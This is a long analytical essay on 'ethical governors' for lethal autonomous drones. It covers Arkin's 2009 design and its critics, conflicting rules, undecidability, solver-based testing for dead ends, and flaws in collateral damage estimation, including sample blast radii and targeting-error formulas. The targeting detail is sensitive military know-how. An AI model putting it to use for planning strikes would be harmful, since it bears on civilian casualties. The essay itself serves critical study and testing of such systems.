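Sharkey argued in 2012 that robots lacked three things they would need to obey the principle of distinction. Their sensors might detect that something was a human, but little else about it. Programmers had no definition of a civilian to encode, because the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and the 1977 Protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Even with good sensors and a definition, machines would lack the battlefield awareness that soldiers use to interpret what they see. His example was the Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on enemy radar but cannot distinguish radar on an anti-aircraft station from radar on a school roof. He accepted that machines might manage limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable.

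He and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman repeated the argument in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013). They also criticized the term "ethical governor" as a wishful mnemonic, a phrase the computer scientist Drew McDermott had coined for labels that describe what programmers hope their code does. McDermott suggested renaming the part something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it did what the original label described. Sharkey and Suchman's criticism applies even better to the assertion TargetDiscriminated, because a reader of the rules who saw G0034 in its place would ask what makes it true.

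Arkin answered critics of this kind in the same journal that summer. He argued in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that machines should be judged by whether they can obey the laws of war better than human soldiers, who have a dismal record. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. Its sensors could eventually be better than a soldier's eyes, and it need not suffer from fear, anger or "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to what one already expects. He cited the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He proposed using such machines only in narrow situations and alongside soldiers, not in the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time.

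Arkin and Sharkey agreed more about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Arkin lists target discrimination, and recognising people who are out of action, among the "profound technological challenges" still to be solved. He supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards, while Sharkey wanted a permanent ban. They disagreed over whether the problem would ever be solved, and whether performing better than human soldiers would be good enough.

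Sharkey's first point has weakened since then, as image recognition has improved enormously. His second needs restating, because a modern classifier learns from labelled examples and doesn't need a written definition of a civilian. The lack of a definition still makes the training labels unreliable, since whoever labels a photograph often can't see from it whether a man belongs to a militia. His third point is the most open. The drone examples show a strong model using context in a way he doubted machines soon would, but they don't involve people, let alone people who are trying to deceive it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), though favourable to modern autonomous weapons, still sets out this objection as the critics' case, including the subtle cues that mark someone who is trying to surrender.

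Arkin's best argument is that a robot can risk holding fire when it is uncertain. This works if the robot's confidence estimates are calibrated, so that they fall when it is likely to be wrong. In an unfamiliar place, a robot with an overconfident detector would shoot without hesitation, even though it has no fear or anger.

His comparison with soldiers also needs evidence that is hard to get. The analysis of more than 2,000 incidents shows that people misidentify civilians, but it counts only cases that ended in civilian casualties. Because it leaves out the times when soldiers correctly left a farmer alone, it can't provide a human error rate to compare with a machine's. For a fair comparison, soldiers and machines would have to judge the same scenes, with the same sensors and the same time to decide.

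Some critics would object to autonomous targeting even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than its opponents have admitted. But he argues that distinction rests on respect for the humanity of one's enemies as well as on the number of wrongful deaths, and that a machine that selects them as targets may fail to show that respect, however accurate it is.

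## Conflicting rules and cases with no valid outcome

Even when a governor identifies everyone in a scene correctly, its rules may conflict and leave it with no acceptable output. The 2009 design resolves nearly all such conflicts by holding fire. This is a sensible default for a drone looking for targets, but sometimes holding fire also breaks a rule or is no longer possible.

### Why the 2009 governor almost always returns something

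Each of the governor's four tests can pass or fail, which gives 16 combinations. The weapon fires in one of them, and the other 15 end in the null response, including those where the damage estimator returns "failure" because it found no acceptable way to attack.

The governor forbids only lethal actions, so the null response is always available, even when an order requires an attack. In one of the Georgia Tech simulations, for example, an obligation requires the drone to engage enemy convoys. A soldier under the same obligation would breach it by letting a convoy pass. The governor treats the obligation only as a condition for firing, so it records no breach if a prohibition blocks the attack.

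The sequence of the tests also hides the conflict. Once a prohibition blocks an attack, the governor never evaluates the obligations, so its report lists the prohibition but not the order that required the attack. A commander who read the report would see a routine refusal. The governor could evaluate both sets of rules every time and log any conflict with very little extra computing.

The design can still fail to return a decision if the software crashes or the planner and governor get stuck in a loop.

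### "Must" and "must not" in logic

Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, writes O(A) for "A is obligatory". A ban on A is then O(¬A), a duty not to do A. The standard form of this logic assumes that duties never conflict:

O(A) → ¬O(¬A).

If an action is obligatory, then refraining from it is not obligatory. "The drone must attack the convoy" and "the drone must not attack the convoy" therefore contradict each other. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a reasoning engine that accepted both duties could derive permission to bomb a hospital.

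The Georgia Tech prototype avoids this because its formulas describe facts rather than duties. They state, for example, whether the target is a convoy and whether a hospital is nearby, and a separate label marks each rule as an obligation or a prohibition. Both facts can be true without contradiction, and the fixed order of the tests decides what happens.

That order doesn't help when two rules of the same kind conflict. *A model for prohibition and obligation dilemmas generation in virtual environments* (2019) defines two such conflicts. In an obligation dilemma, an agent is required to do both *a*₁ and *a*₂, and can do either but not both. In a prohibition dilemma, both actions are forbidden, but the agent can't avoid doing at least one of them. A drone with one bomb left and orders to engage two convoys faces an obligation dilemma. The 2009 governor wouldn't detect the dilemma because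 it evaluates one proposed attack at a time.

### Where holding fire fails

Suppose enemy fire has pinned down a patrol beside a shrine, and the drone overhead is its only support. The rules of engagement require the drone to defend the patrol, but the attackers are so close to the shrine that the cultural property rule blocks any strike on them. The governor therefore holds fire. A commander might accept that decision, but the patrol may die as a result.

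After a missile leaves the aircraft, doing nothing means letting it hit the target. If children walk up to the target ten seconds after launch, the missile can continue, turn left into houses or turn right onto a busy road. It has to come down somewhere, so this is a prohibition dilemma, in which every available action is forbidden.

This choice doesn't arise for the 2009 governor, which can't control a released weapon, but it does for designs that can abort in flight. Musandu (2014), whose *Humanitarian Algorithms* criticised Arkin's governor as a bottleneck, wants his own safety switch on missiles as well as on the aircraft that carry them. In his example, a missile is flying towards what appears to be a man planting a roadside bomb, detects that the target is a toddler playing marbles, and aborts. The rule doesn't specify where the missile should go instead.

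Replanning can also get stuck in a loop. The published algorithm doesn't require the planner to act on the reason for a refusal, so if the scene hasn't changed, the planner may propose the same action and the governor will block it again.

In the demonstrations this would do little harm, because a drone whose strike is blocked resumes its route and soon leaves the enemy behind. But a drone ordered to circle over the patrol would stay, and it could fail to help the patrol even if every ruling were correct and it could lawfully have attacked a second group of enemies further from the shrine. The planner should therefore apply the rule that blocked one plan when it makes the next. The governor should count identical proposals and respond differently after a fixed number.

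### Ranking rules and choosing the least violation

The 2009 governor has only two ranks, with every prohibition above every obligation. Commanders could add more, for example by ranking the defence of friendly troops above the mission boundary but below the protection of hospitals. The drone could then cross the boundary to save a patrol. Ranking is easy to inspect, and it settles any conflict between rules of different rank. It can't resolve the missile case, because the people in the houses and the people on the road have the same protection. It also ignores how serious each breach is, so if protecting shrines ranks above protecting patrols, the governor would have to accept the deaths of any number of soldiers to avoid chipping a shrine's wall.

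Another method is to choose the option with the least serious violation. Dennis and Fisher describe a system called ETHAN that does this for unmanned aircraft in exceptional circumstances. A planner proposes several plans and marks each with the principles it would violate, such as not colliding with people, not colliding with other aircraft or obeying the rules of the air. ETHAN ranks the plans using a policy written for that context and chooses the least bad. Its developers used model checking to verify that it would violate a principle only if every other available plan was worse.

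Choosing the least violation would let the governor select an outcome for the diverted missile. For a weapon that has not yet fired, however, it removes the governor's main safeguard, because an unlawful strike could go ahead if the software rated holding fire as worse. One bad estimate of the danger to a patrol could lead to such a strike.

Someone also has to supply the order. GenEth, another system in Dennis and Fisher's survey, learns it from professional ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. It scores two options on each ethical feature, such as privacy or patient safety, and uses the differences between the scores to decide which is preferable. For a care robot with six possible actions, the resulting principle divided the comparisons into 13 regions. A policy for weapons would probably need many more, and ethicists would disagree about more of them.

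Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, show how a scoring rule can cause a machine to abandon a duty without anyone intending this. They simulated a rescue vehicle on a grid with hazardous areas and several victims, each of whom dies after a deadline. A user assigns it to rescue one victim, John. On the way, it discovers another, Sheila.

One version of the vehicle makes a detour if doing so raises this score:

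U = 100 × rescued + 50 × aboard − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time.

The software calculates the score at the moment Sheila would be aboard. If the detour loses 10 points for time and crosses no hazards, the score rises by 40 and the vehicle goes to Sheila. If John's deadline expires shortly afterwards, the calculation leaves out the 100-point penalty for his death. In the worked example, John dies. When the researchers add a rule against entering hazards, the vehicle takes a safer route to Sheila, but John still dies. In another version, the software first checks whether a detour would leave enough time to save John. That vehicle refuses the detour, rescues John and then picks up a third victim, Max.

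No weapons were involved, but a governor with prohibitions and a harm score could abandon a patrol in the same way. To make it keep a commitment, its designers have to program a check for that commitment.

Another of the vehicles follows norms without making detours, and its default is the opposite of the governor's. Before each step it looks for an alternative that ranks higher under the norms, and if there isn't one, it takes the original step, even into a hazard. That may be reasonable for a rescue vehicle with only one road to a victim. But a weapon with the same default would carry out a forbidden attack whenever it rated holding fire as no better.

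### Calling a human, or stopping

The 2009 design lets operators override a rule by switching it off. This is appropriate for orders a commander has the authority to change, such as the mission boundary, but no commander can waive the laws of war. A person may also think of an option the governor can't output, such as sending another aircraft or telling the patrol to withdraw. Calling a human requires a working radio link and enough time, and the missile may have neither. If every option is bad, the operator faces the same dilemma.

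Stopping is the most predictable response, and it needs no communications link. It works for a drone that has not fired and whose inaction endangers nobody. A missile in flight can stop only by destroying itself, which still drops debris on someone's land.

If the rules conflict before a missile is released, it is safest for the governor to hold fire and call a human at once. After release, there may be no time to consult anyone, so people must rank the possible outcomes by harm before the mission.

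### The key clash rule

Musandu's protocol handles conflicts between rules by waiting. Each time the weapon senses a target, it compiles a "codified key", a time-stamped record of what the target is, what it is doing, what else is nearby and what fuel and weapons remain. The protocol sends the key to 14 switching rules and a copy to a command module. For example, one rule starts a pre-programmed attack, and others forbid an attack, invite a human operator to carry it out or keep a surrendered target under observation. If a key triggers more than one rule, the command module declares a "key clash", cancels any action the weapon has not yet carried out and waits for the next key.

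Waiting works well when the conflict is temporary. If a soldier fires at the drone and then raises his hands, one key might trigger both the rule for attacking an aggressor and the rule for surrender, and this conflict cancels the attack. The next key shows him standing still with his hands up, so only the surrender rule applies.

But waiting doesn't resolve the conflict if the facts stay the same. In Musandu's own list, for example, one rule disarms the weapon if it can no longer move, and another destroys it under the same condition. Read literally, both apply to any immobilised weapon, so the command module cancels both and waits. The next key shows that the weapon still can't move, and the rules clash again. The weapon could stay armed until somebody found it.

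The list includes one rule for overriding an earlier key and another for leaving it in place, perhaps to deal with such cases. But these are also switching rules, so triggering either one along with the others would count as a clash. Musandu sets no limit on the number of waits, and any governor that used his method would need one, along with a fixed response for when it is reached. He wrote no code for the protocol and reports no trials, so how often clashes would occur is unknown.

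### A dilemma that no program can decide

Matthias Englert, Sandra Siebert and Martin Ziegler make a more fundamental argument in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, using four versions of the trolley problem. In the simplest, both tracks have people on them, so neither choice is right. In two others, a right choice exists but the agent can't know it, because a villain may be about to change her mind about flipping a railway switch, or rust may have jammed the switch without anyone realising. In the last version, there is a right choice, the agent has all the information that determines it and nothing happens by chance, but no program can always find it.

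In that version, the villain claims to have reformed, writes new control software for the switch and hands over the source code. A robot must detain her until it has established whether any input could make the software send a train onto a track where people are working. The robot should release her if no such input exists and keep her in custody otherwise.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing's work in 1936 showed that no program can do this in every case. The proof is short:

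1. Suppose a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Build a program H′ that takes any program B and uses H to ask whether B stops when it receives its own code as input. If the answer is yes, H′ runs forever. If the answer is no, H′ stops.
3. Run H′ on its own code. If it stops, H must have answered that it doesn't. If it runs forever, H must have answered that it stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

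Englert and his colleagues then apply this to the switch. For any program B and input *y*, they describe control software that receives a signal *n* bits long and simulates the first *n* steps of B running on *y*. If B stops within those steps, the software executes the line that misdirects the train. Otherwise it ends harmlessly. The software always finishes, in time proportional to the length of the signal. But some signal will trigger the dangerous line if and only if B eventually stops on *y*. A robot that could always tell whether any signal can trigger that line could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

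In the military version of this scenario, terrorists have tampered with the autopilots of self-driving vehicles and are crashing whole convoys. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the software and must use deadly force if, and only if, it is malicious. Any program the drones run will, in some cases, misclassify sound software as malicious or malicious software as sound, or never reach an answer. The first error is a false permission, which could kill innocent passengers. The second is a false suppression, which would let an attack continue. The third is a case with no valid outcome.

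### Finite machines and deadlines

A governor of the 2009 type never has to answer such a question, because it evaluates short formulas over a fixed list of assertions, which takes a limited number of steps. A rule could introduce undecidability through a condition such as "the vehicle's software is malicious", but the difficulty would lie in establishing whether the software is malicious. If another system supplied that answer, the governor could apply the rule.

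The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real autopilot has. A machine with *k* bits of memory has at most 2ᵏ states. A checker can run it on a fixed input until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, and if it returns to one, it will repeat itself forever. The question is therefore decidable in principle. But a single kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and so allows up to 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits, so finite memory doesn't make the check feasible in practice.

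A deadline guarantees an output. If the drone has 30 seconds to inspect a vehicle, it can hold fire when the check is unfinished, but it will then let through malicious software that takes longer to analyse. Englert and colleagues deliberately gave their robot unlimited time and point out that a time limit would only make its task harder.

They also concede that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial, since the theorem is about the worst case. More practically, they suggest requiring manufacturers to supply a proof that their software meets its specification. A computer can routinely check a finished proof. An inspector can then reject software that comes without one, although some of that software will be sound.

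The argument shows that no one can promise a machine will always recognise the right choice, but it gives little reason to expect an ordinary governor to freeze. Englert and his colleagues worry that a government could use their theorem to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable exception. That excuse would be false for a rule set built from a short list of yes-or-no conditions, because testers can find every case with no valid outcome in the written rules before the weapon flies.

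### Finding dead ends before a mission

Suppose a drone has three possible outputs: it can fire, hold fire or refer the decision to an operator. Its rules are:

1. If friendly troops are under attack, it must fire on the attackers or refer the decision.
2. If the enemy is beside a hospital, it must not fire.
3. If the radio link is down, it must not refer the decision.

Each rule is reasonable alone. The three conditions give eight possible states, so a tester can list them all and, for each one, cross out the outputs that break a rule.

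| Troops under attack | Enemy beside a hospital | Link down | Outputs that break no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Fire, hold, refer |
| No | No | Yes | Fire, hold |
| No | Yes | No | Hold, refer |
| No | Yes | Yes | Hold |
| Yes | No | No | Fire, refer |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fire |
| Yes | Yes | No | Refer |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The last state is a dead end, in which the 2009 governor would hold fire and log an ordinary refusal. Commanders and lawyers who have found this state in advance can decide what they want to happen. They might accept the refusal and tell the troops not to rely on the drone near the hospital, or they might send a second radio relay to make the state less likely.

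The test works only because the first rule makes holding fire a breach. If the tester copied the 2009 treatment of obligations, in which an order to attack is only a condition for firing, "hold" would appear in every row and the rule set would pass. Testers should therefore write obligations as duties that can be breached by not acting, even if the governor doesn't.

Each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of states. Twenty conditions give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states, and a computer that checks a million states a second can check them all in about a second. The same computer would take nearly 13 days for forty conditions and more than 36,000 years for sixty.

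For larger sets, testers can use a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. To find a dead end, the tester uses the solver to search for a state in which firing, holding fire and referring the decision each break a rule. For the drone, the solver would return the last row of the table.

A solver can skip whole groups of states. If holding fire is a breach only when troops are under attack, a solver looking for a case with no valid outcome sets that condition to "yes" and skips the half of the states where it is "no". Each further value that the rules force halves the remaining states again. Solvers can handle many formulas with thousands of conditions, though some formulas are still too hard for them. The tester also has to supply basic facts, such as that a target can't be both inside and outside the mission area,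 or the solver may report cases that could never occur.

A table of single moments misses conflicts that develop over time. A missile might have to abort within five seconds if a civilian appears, but also avoid coming down near houses. The launch breaks neither rule, but the missile may later reach a point where it can't obey both. Researchers have built tools for such conflicts in civilian robots, using SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, which have the form "when this happens, then do that".

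*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes one such tool. It looks for "vacuous conflicts", in which triggering a rule always leads to a violation, and "situational conflicts", in which triggering a rule leads to a violation only in certain circumstances. In an example with a care robot, a person has fallen and doesn't consent to a call to the emergency services. When the smoke alarm then goes off, two rules that usually work together conflict. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes situational conflicts as dead ends where a conflict has become inevitable. It recommends fixing vacuous conflicts first, because any situation that triggers a rule with a vacuous conflict also creates a conflict.

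The tool translates the rules into first-order logic, which can express events and their timing, and passes them to a solver. The solver returns either an example of the conflict or a proof that none exists. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) describes the method and shows that its first step, rewriting the rules in a simpler form, lengthens them only in proportion to their original length. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) argues from the wording of such rules that classical logic can represent them, so the checks don't require a special logic of duty.

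LEGOS-SLEEC can also check for insufficient rules, which a robot could obey in full while still doing something undesirable. This check could reveal a forgotten prohibition, but testers have to describe the undesirable behaviour first, so it can't reveal a danger nobody has thought of.

Once testers have listed the cases with no valid outcome, they should run each one on the actual governor in simulation. These cases have no correct output, so testers must compare the governor's response with the fallback that commanders chose in advance. Testers should also give the governor the same blocked proposal a hundred times with the scene unchanged. The governor fails this test if it gives the same refusal every time and never alerts anyone.

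## Wrong damage estimates and harm to infrastructure

A strike that passes the tests for discrimination, prohibitions and obligations must still pass the proportionality search, which the collateral damage estimator runs. If the estimator mispredicts the harm, the governor can permit a strike that destroys an apartment building, even if it identified everyone correctly and its rules did not conflict.

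Every weapon and damage figure below from the 2009 prototype is hypothetical.

### How the search works

The published listing starts from a target, its military necessity and its setting, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the most effective weapon for the target, and set the lowest harm found so far to infinity.
2. Go through every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target.
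3. Discard any position that breaks a prohibition, such as one from which the blast would damage a hospital.
4. Calculate the harm from each remaining position. If it is lower than the lowest so far, keep that position.
5. If the harm is too high for the target's necessity, or no position satisfies the prohibitions, switch to a less effective weapon and return to step 2. If no weapons are left, return "failure".
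6. Otherwise, return the weapon and release position.

The governor permits the strike if the search finds at least one acceptable combination of weapon and position. It blocks the strike if every combination breaks a prohibition, or if some are lawful but all of those would cause too much damage. The listing returns the same "failure" for both refusals. A commander would want to know the reason, because a smaller weapon on another aircraft might solve a problem of excessive damage but wouldn't help if the target is inside a hospital.

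The harm score, which the designers call "carnage", combines structural damage with expected casualties among non-combatants, combatants and friendly troops. The 2009 report gives no weights for these, so a tester can't tell how many damaged houses count as much as one death. It is also unclear whether dead enemy soldiers raise the score. If they do, the search will favour positions from which the weapon would kill fewer of the soldiers it is meant to attack.

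The report gives these sample figures for attacks on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Effectiveness against the convoy | Combatant casualty radius | Non-combatant casualty radius | Structural damage radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The radius within which the bomb may kill civilians is 100 times the missile's, so the area is 10,000 times as large. Choosing a different weapon can therefore change the predicted harm far more than moving the release position.

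### The necessity table

The estimator uses a second table, which lists the levels of collateral damage that each military necessity score permits.

| Military necessity | No damage | Low damage | Medium damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
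| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Scores of 3 and 4 have the same effect. A score of 5 removes the limit, because "High" is the top category and has no stated ceiling. The table would therefore permit a strike on a target scored 5 even if the strike was expected to kill ten thousand civilians. The law has no such exemption, because harm can be excessive in relation to any target.

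The designers intended these values only as examples, and a real table would presumably have more rows and numerical limits. Near a limit, though, a small difference in the forecast could still change the decision. If "low" meant up to two expected deaths, a forecast of 2.0 would pass at a score of 2 and a forecast of 2.1 would fail, but no estimator is anywhere near that precise. Testers should run cases just below, on and just above each limit to check that the code categorizes them correctly, then measure how often a small error in the estimate reverses the decision.

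### A convoy, two buildings and a taxi

In the second published scenario, the drone identifies an enemy convoy in a kill zone. There is a hospital a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack, and an order to engage enemy convoys obligates the drone to carry it out. The governor therefore begins searching for a weapon and release position.

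The governor rejects one position because the bomb's structural damage circle would cover the hospital, which it is prohibited from damaging. No such prohibition covers the apartment building, but the governor rejects positions that would damage it because the convoy isn't important enough to justify that much harm. It then finds a position from which the bomb would damage neither building, although the blast may kill whoever is in the taxi. The governor permits the strike because no position brings the expected casualties to zero and the table allows limited harm at this level of necessity. Arkin and colleagues reuse the scenario in their current work on testing, which a later section covers.

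The hospital would be safe from the bomb at any level of necessity, but the apartment building's safety depends on the convoy's necessity score. If planners had given the convoy a 5, the search would still have selected a bomb position that spared the building if it found one, but otherwise it could have selected one that destroyed the building. The convoy's published score is uncertain because the mission description gives likely targets a 2, while the account of the attack describes the convoy's necessity as moderate. If moderate means 3, the table would have permitted medium damage as well.

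The bomb's structural radius is 500 feet, but its non-combatant radius is 2,000 feet, so people in an apartment building 800 feet from the explosion would be inside the casualty circle even if the building were not damaged. The governor's account of likely deaths includes only the taxi. Perhaps both buildings were more than 2,000 feet away, or perhaps the estimator treats anyone inside an undamaged building as safe, which would be a poor assumption because people standing at windows could still be hurt.

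The drone might also have been able to spare the taxi. It carries four Hellfires, whose casualty radius is only 20 feet. If each has an independent 20% chance of destroying the convoy, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. That is well below the bomb's 90%, but the missiles might have killed no civilians. Walzer's double intention might favour that trade, but the listing never evaluates it because the search stops once it finds that the bomb is acceptable.

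### Reviewing the pseudocode

The listing is pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-English. The following faults are in the outline, but the program that ran the simulations may have had none of them. They matter because another team might build a governor from the published version.

The search stops at the first acceptable weapon. It finds that weapon's least harmful position, but it doesn't check whether a weaker weapon would do less harm. Simply choosing the lowest harm would not work either, because the chain gun would nearly always win despite its 2% effectiveness. A better search would set a minimum chance of success, then choose the least harmful option that meets it. (Comparing every weapon takes more computing time, which the next section discusses.)

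The final check also tests the wrong variable. It uses "Carnage", which holds the harm of the last position the search calculated, instead of "MinimumCarnage", which holds the harm of the selected position. In an invented example, the target's necessity allows harm of up to 3. The bomb has a harm score of 2 from position A and 6 from position B, and a missile has a score of 0 from position C.

| What the program does | If it examines A before B | If it examines B before A |
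|---|---|---|
| Tests the last position, as in the listing | Missile from C, harm 0 | Bomb from A, harm 2 |
| Tests the selected position | Bomb from A, harm 2 | Bomb from A, harm 2 |
| Compares every weapon | Missile from C, harm 0 | Missile from C, harm 0 |

In the first row, the search order determines who might die. When the program examines B last, it finds a score of 6, rejects the bomb and reaches the harmless missile by chance. Correcting only the final check would make that outcome worse, because the program would then stop at the bomb.

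If the drone has no missiles left and the program examines B last, the program refuses a strike that the necessity table permits. The faulty check typically errs by wrongly suppressing strikes. It can't by itself let through a strike above the limit, because the selected position is never worse than the last one calculated.

The listing leaves some smaller gaps for the programmer to resolve. It doesn't reset the lowest harm when it changes weapons, and its last line doesn't make clear whether "Weapon" means the selected weapon or the current one. A careless implementation could pair the missile with a release position that the search had chosen for the bomb. If no position would destroy the target, the program never calculates any harm and might return an empty answer instead of "failure". The listing also misspells the variable for the lowest harm on the line that first sets it.

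Testers can find such faults without knowing the correct estimate for any scene. They can shuffle the order of the positions and check that the answer stays the same, or add civilians and check that a refusal never becomes a permission. The faulty check can fail the second test if testers add a protected building instead of civilians. Suppose the program has refused the bomb because it examined B last. If a tester puts a shrine near B, B breaks a prohibition and the program skips it. The last harm calculated is then A's score of 2, so the program permits the bomb. The strike from A was already within the limit, but adding a protected building should never cause the program to permit it.

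### Missing buildings and misleading circles

If a hospital is not on the map and the sensors do not identify it, the prohibition does not protect it, as with the missing cemetery. The damage estimate then also leaves out the hospital's patients.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out how US forces estimate damage. A newer edition dates from July 2024, according to a training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026), but the 2015 text is still a useful guide to what can go wrong. Under the 2015 text, commands are to use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver if nothing in the area appears to have changed. A charity could open a clinic in an empty warehouse well within that time, and the images would not show it.

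Testers can check for this by removing one building at a time from the governor's map while leaving it in the simulated world. They then record whether the sensors detect the building and whether the governor chooses a strike it would have rejected with the complete map. In the convoy scenario, removing the hospital from the map could lead the governor to allow the previously rejected release position that would damage the hospital.

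A map can also store a building in the wrong form. If it stores a hospital as a single point at the building's centre, 600 feet from the explosion, the hospital appears to be outside the bomb's 500-foot circle. But if the hospital is 300 feet long and one end faces the explosion, its nearest wall is only 450 feet away. The US method calls for an accurate outline of each protected site for reasons like this. Testers should place buildings' walls, as well as their centre points, just inside and just outside the circle.

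The circles are approximations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report that most of the lethal effects in weapon tests occurred ahead of the warhead, so a circle based on the average distance would be too small in front and too large behind. The effects can also travel much further over flat, open ground than the published tables assume, while walls may stop them. Testers can keep the target in the same place and bring the weapon in from eight directions. If the predicted harm is the same each time, the model does not account for direction.

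The bomb may also miss its aim point. The US method combines two errors, each given as the distance within which 90% of cases fall. CE90 covers how accurately the weapon lands, and TLE90 covers how accurately planners have located the target:

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²).

If the errors were 30 and 40 feet, the total would be 50 feet (the square root of the sum of their squares). A bomb aimed 520 feet from the hospital could then land 470 feet away and damage it, even though the governor's 500-foot circle around the aim point missed the building by 20 feet. The published sample figures for the prototype's weapons include no such error. A tester can run the same strike a thousand times, varying the impact point realistically, and count how often the hospital falls inside the circle around that point.

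Moving targets add to the uncertainty. A convoy travelling at 40 km/h covers about 730 feet in 20 seconds, more than the bomb's structural radius. If the bomb follows the convoy, its damage circle moves too, perhaps towards the hospital. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest drawing circles around the buildings along the expected route and treating a strike as low-risk only if the target will be outside them when the weapon explodes. That would suit a governor well because the circles stay fixed.

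Even the full US method doesn't account for malfunctions, for cars and pedestrians that nobody could predict would be there, or for secondary explosions, such as from a burning fuel tank. A military convoy may well be carrying fuel and ammunition. The governor counted the taxi in the scenario because the drone had clearly identified it standing there, but another taxi could turn into the road after the drone had released the bomb.

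### Power stations, water and later harm

Dual-use sites serve both military and civilian purposes. A power station, for example, may supply an air-defence radar, a hospital and a city's drinking-water pumps. The prototype's estimator is poorly suited to such sites because it counts harm only within a few circles around an explosion. If the station is a lawful target and is destroyed, the estimator may count a technician at the gate, but not a patient who dies across the city three days later when the hospital's generator runs out of fuel.

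Under the US method, planners must estimate casualties for every dual-use target, including civilians who work inside. Specialist agencies assess other dangers, such as chemical plumes, flooding from damaged canals and dams, and contamination that threatens health. These checks go far beyond the prototype's circles, but predicting how a power cut would affect hospitals and waterworks requires knowing which facilities depend on which others. That information may not be available from an enemy government, and a drone can't gather it from the air.

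Arkin and colleagues mention that destroying dual-use infrastructure causes problems for civilians after a war, but they treat this as an ethical concern beyond the legal minimum. This is lenient, because if a commander can foresee that a strike will cut off a hospital's electricity, the resulting deaths arguably belong in the legal test of proportionality too.

One useful test runs the estimator twice on the same strike against a power station, changing only what the station supplies. It supplies a factory in the first run, and a hospital and a water plant in the second. The predicted harm should be higher in the second run. If it isn't, the estimator can't assess attacks on infrastructure, and the governor should prohibit such attacks unless a person has analysed them separately.

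### Strikes that are acceptable only one at a time

The governor evaluates each proposal separately and does not add up the harm it has already predicted or caused. A drone that attacks 30 convoys, each with one expected civilian death and a necessity of 2, could therefore pass the proportionality test 30 times if one death counts as low damage.

Approving strikes one at a time isn't necessarily wrong, even though the harm adds up, because destroying 30 convoys also brings a larger military advantage than destroying one. The problem is clearer with infrastructure, where several strikes together can do far more harm than the total each would do alone. If a town has three bridges, losing the first causes delays and losing the second causes long queues, but losing the third cuts the town off from its hospital. An estimator that counts only structural damage treats all three strikes alike. Several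 drones with separate governors could destroy all three bridges within a minute, without any governor calculating the combined effect.

Testers should submit a series of strikes to the governor one at a time, then as a single plan, and compare the decisions. If the governor refuses the plan but permits every strike in it, commanders need to decide which result they want. They could also give the governor a limit on harm for the whole mission, and each permitted strike would use up part of it. For bridges and power lines, the limit would have to apply to lost services, such as the number of people left without a route to a hospital, because a count of damaged structures doesn't measure how the damage affects people.

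### Checking predictions against the damage

Arkin's group later built a component called the ethical adaptor to respond to bad estimates. After each strike, it compares the predicted damage with the damage that the drone's sensors, ground commanders and other intelligence sources report. If the reported damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set amount, the adaptor adds to a running score called "guilt". The designers stress that this is only a variable and that the machine feels nothing. As the score rises, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first. At the maximum score, it disables all weapons until an operator overrides it or people review the mission.

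In the published simulation, an unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive structural damage. Ground forces find that the bomb killed two non-combatants, and the helicopter detects severe damage to a nearby building. The adaptor gives each death 1 point, adds 50 for underestimating casualties by one level and 25 for underestimating structural damage by one level, then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the mission has medium necessity:

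0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

That is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfires, again causes more harm than predicted, and reaches the maximum score of 100, which disables all its weapons. The designers chose all these values arbitrarily.

The adaptor is a sensible safeguard, because a weapon whose predictions are repeatedly wrong shouldn't keep using them. But it acts only after people have died. It also measures only the gap between predicted and actual damage, so 50 strikes that each killed two people as predicted would add nothing to the score. And it can respond only to reported damage. In the simulation, ground forces found the dead, but a drone operating alone might record a collapsed building and no casualties.

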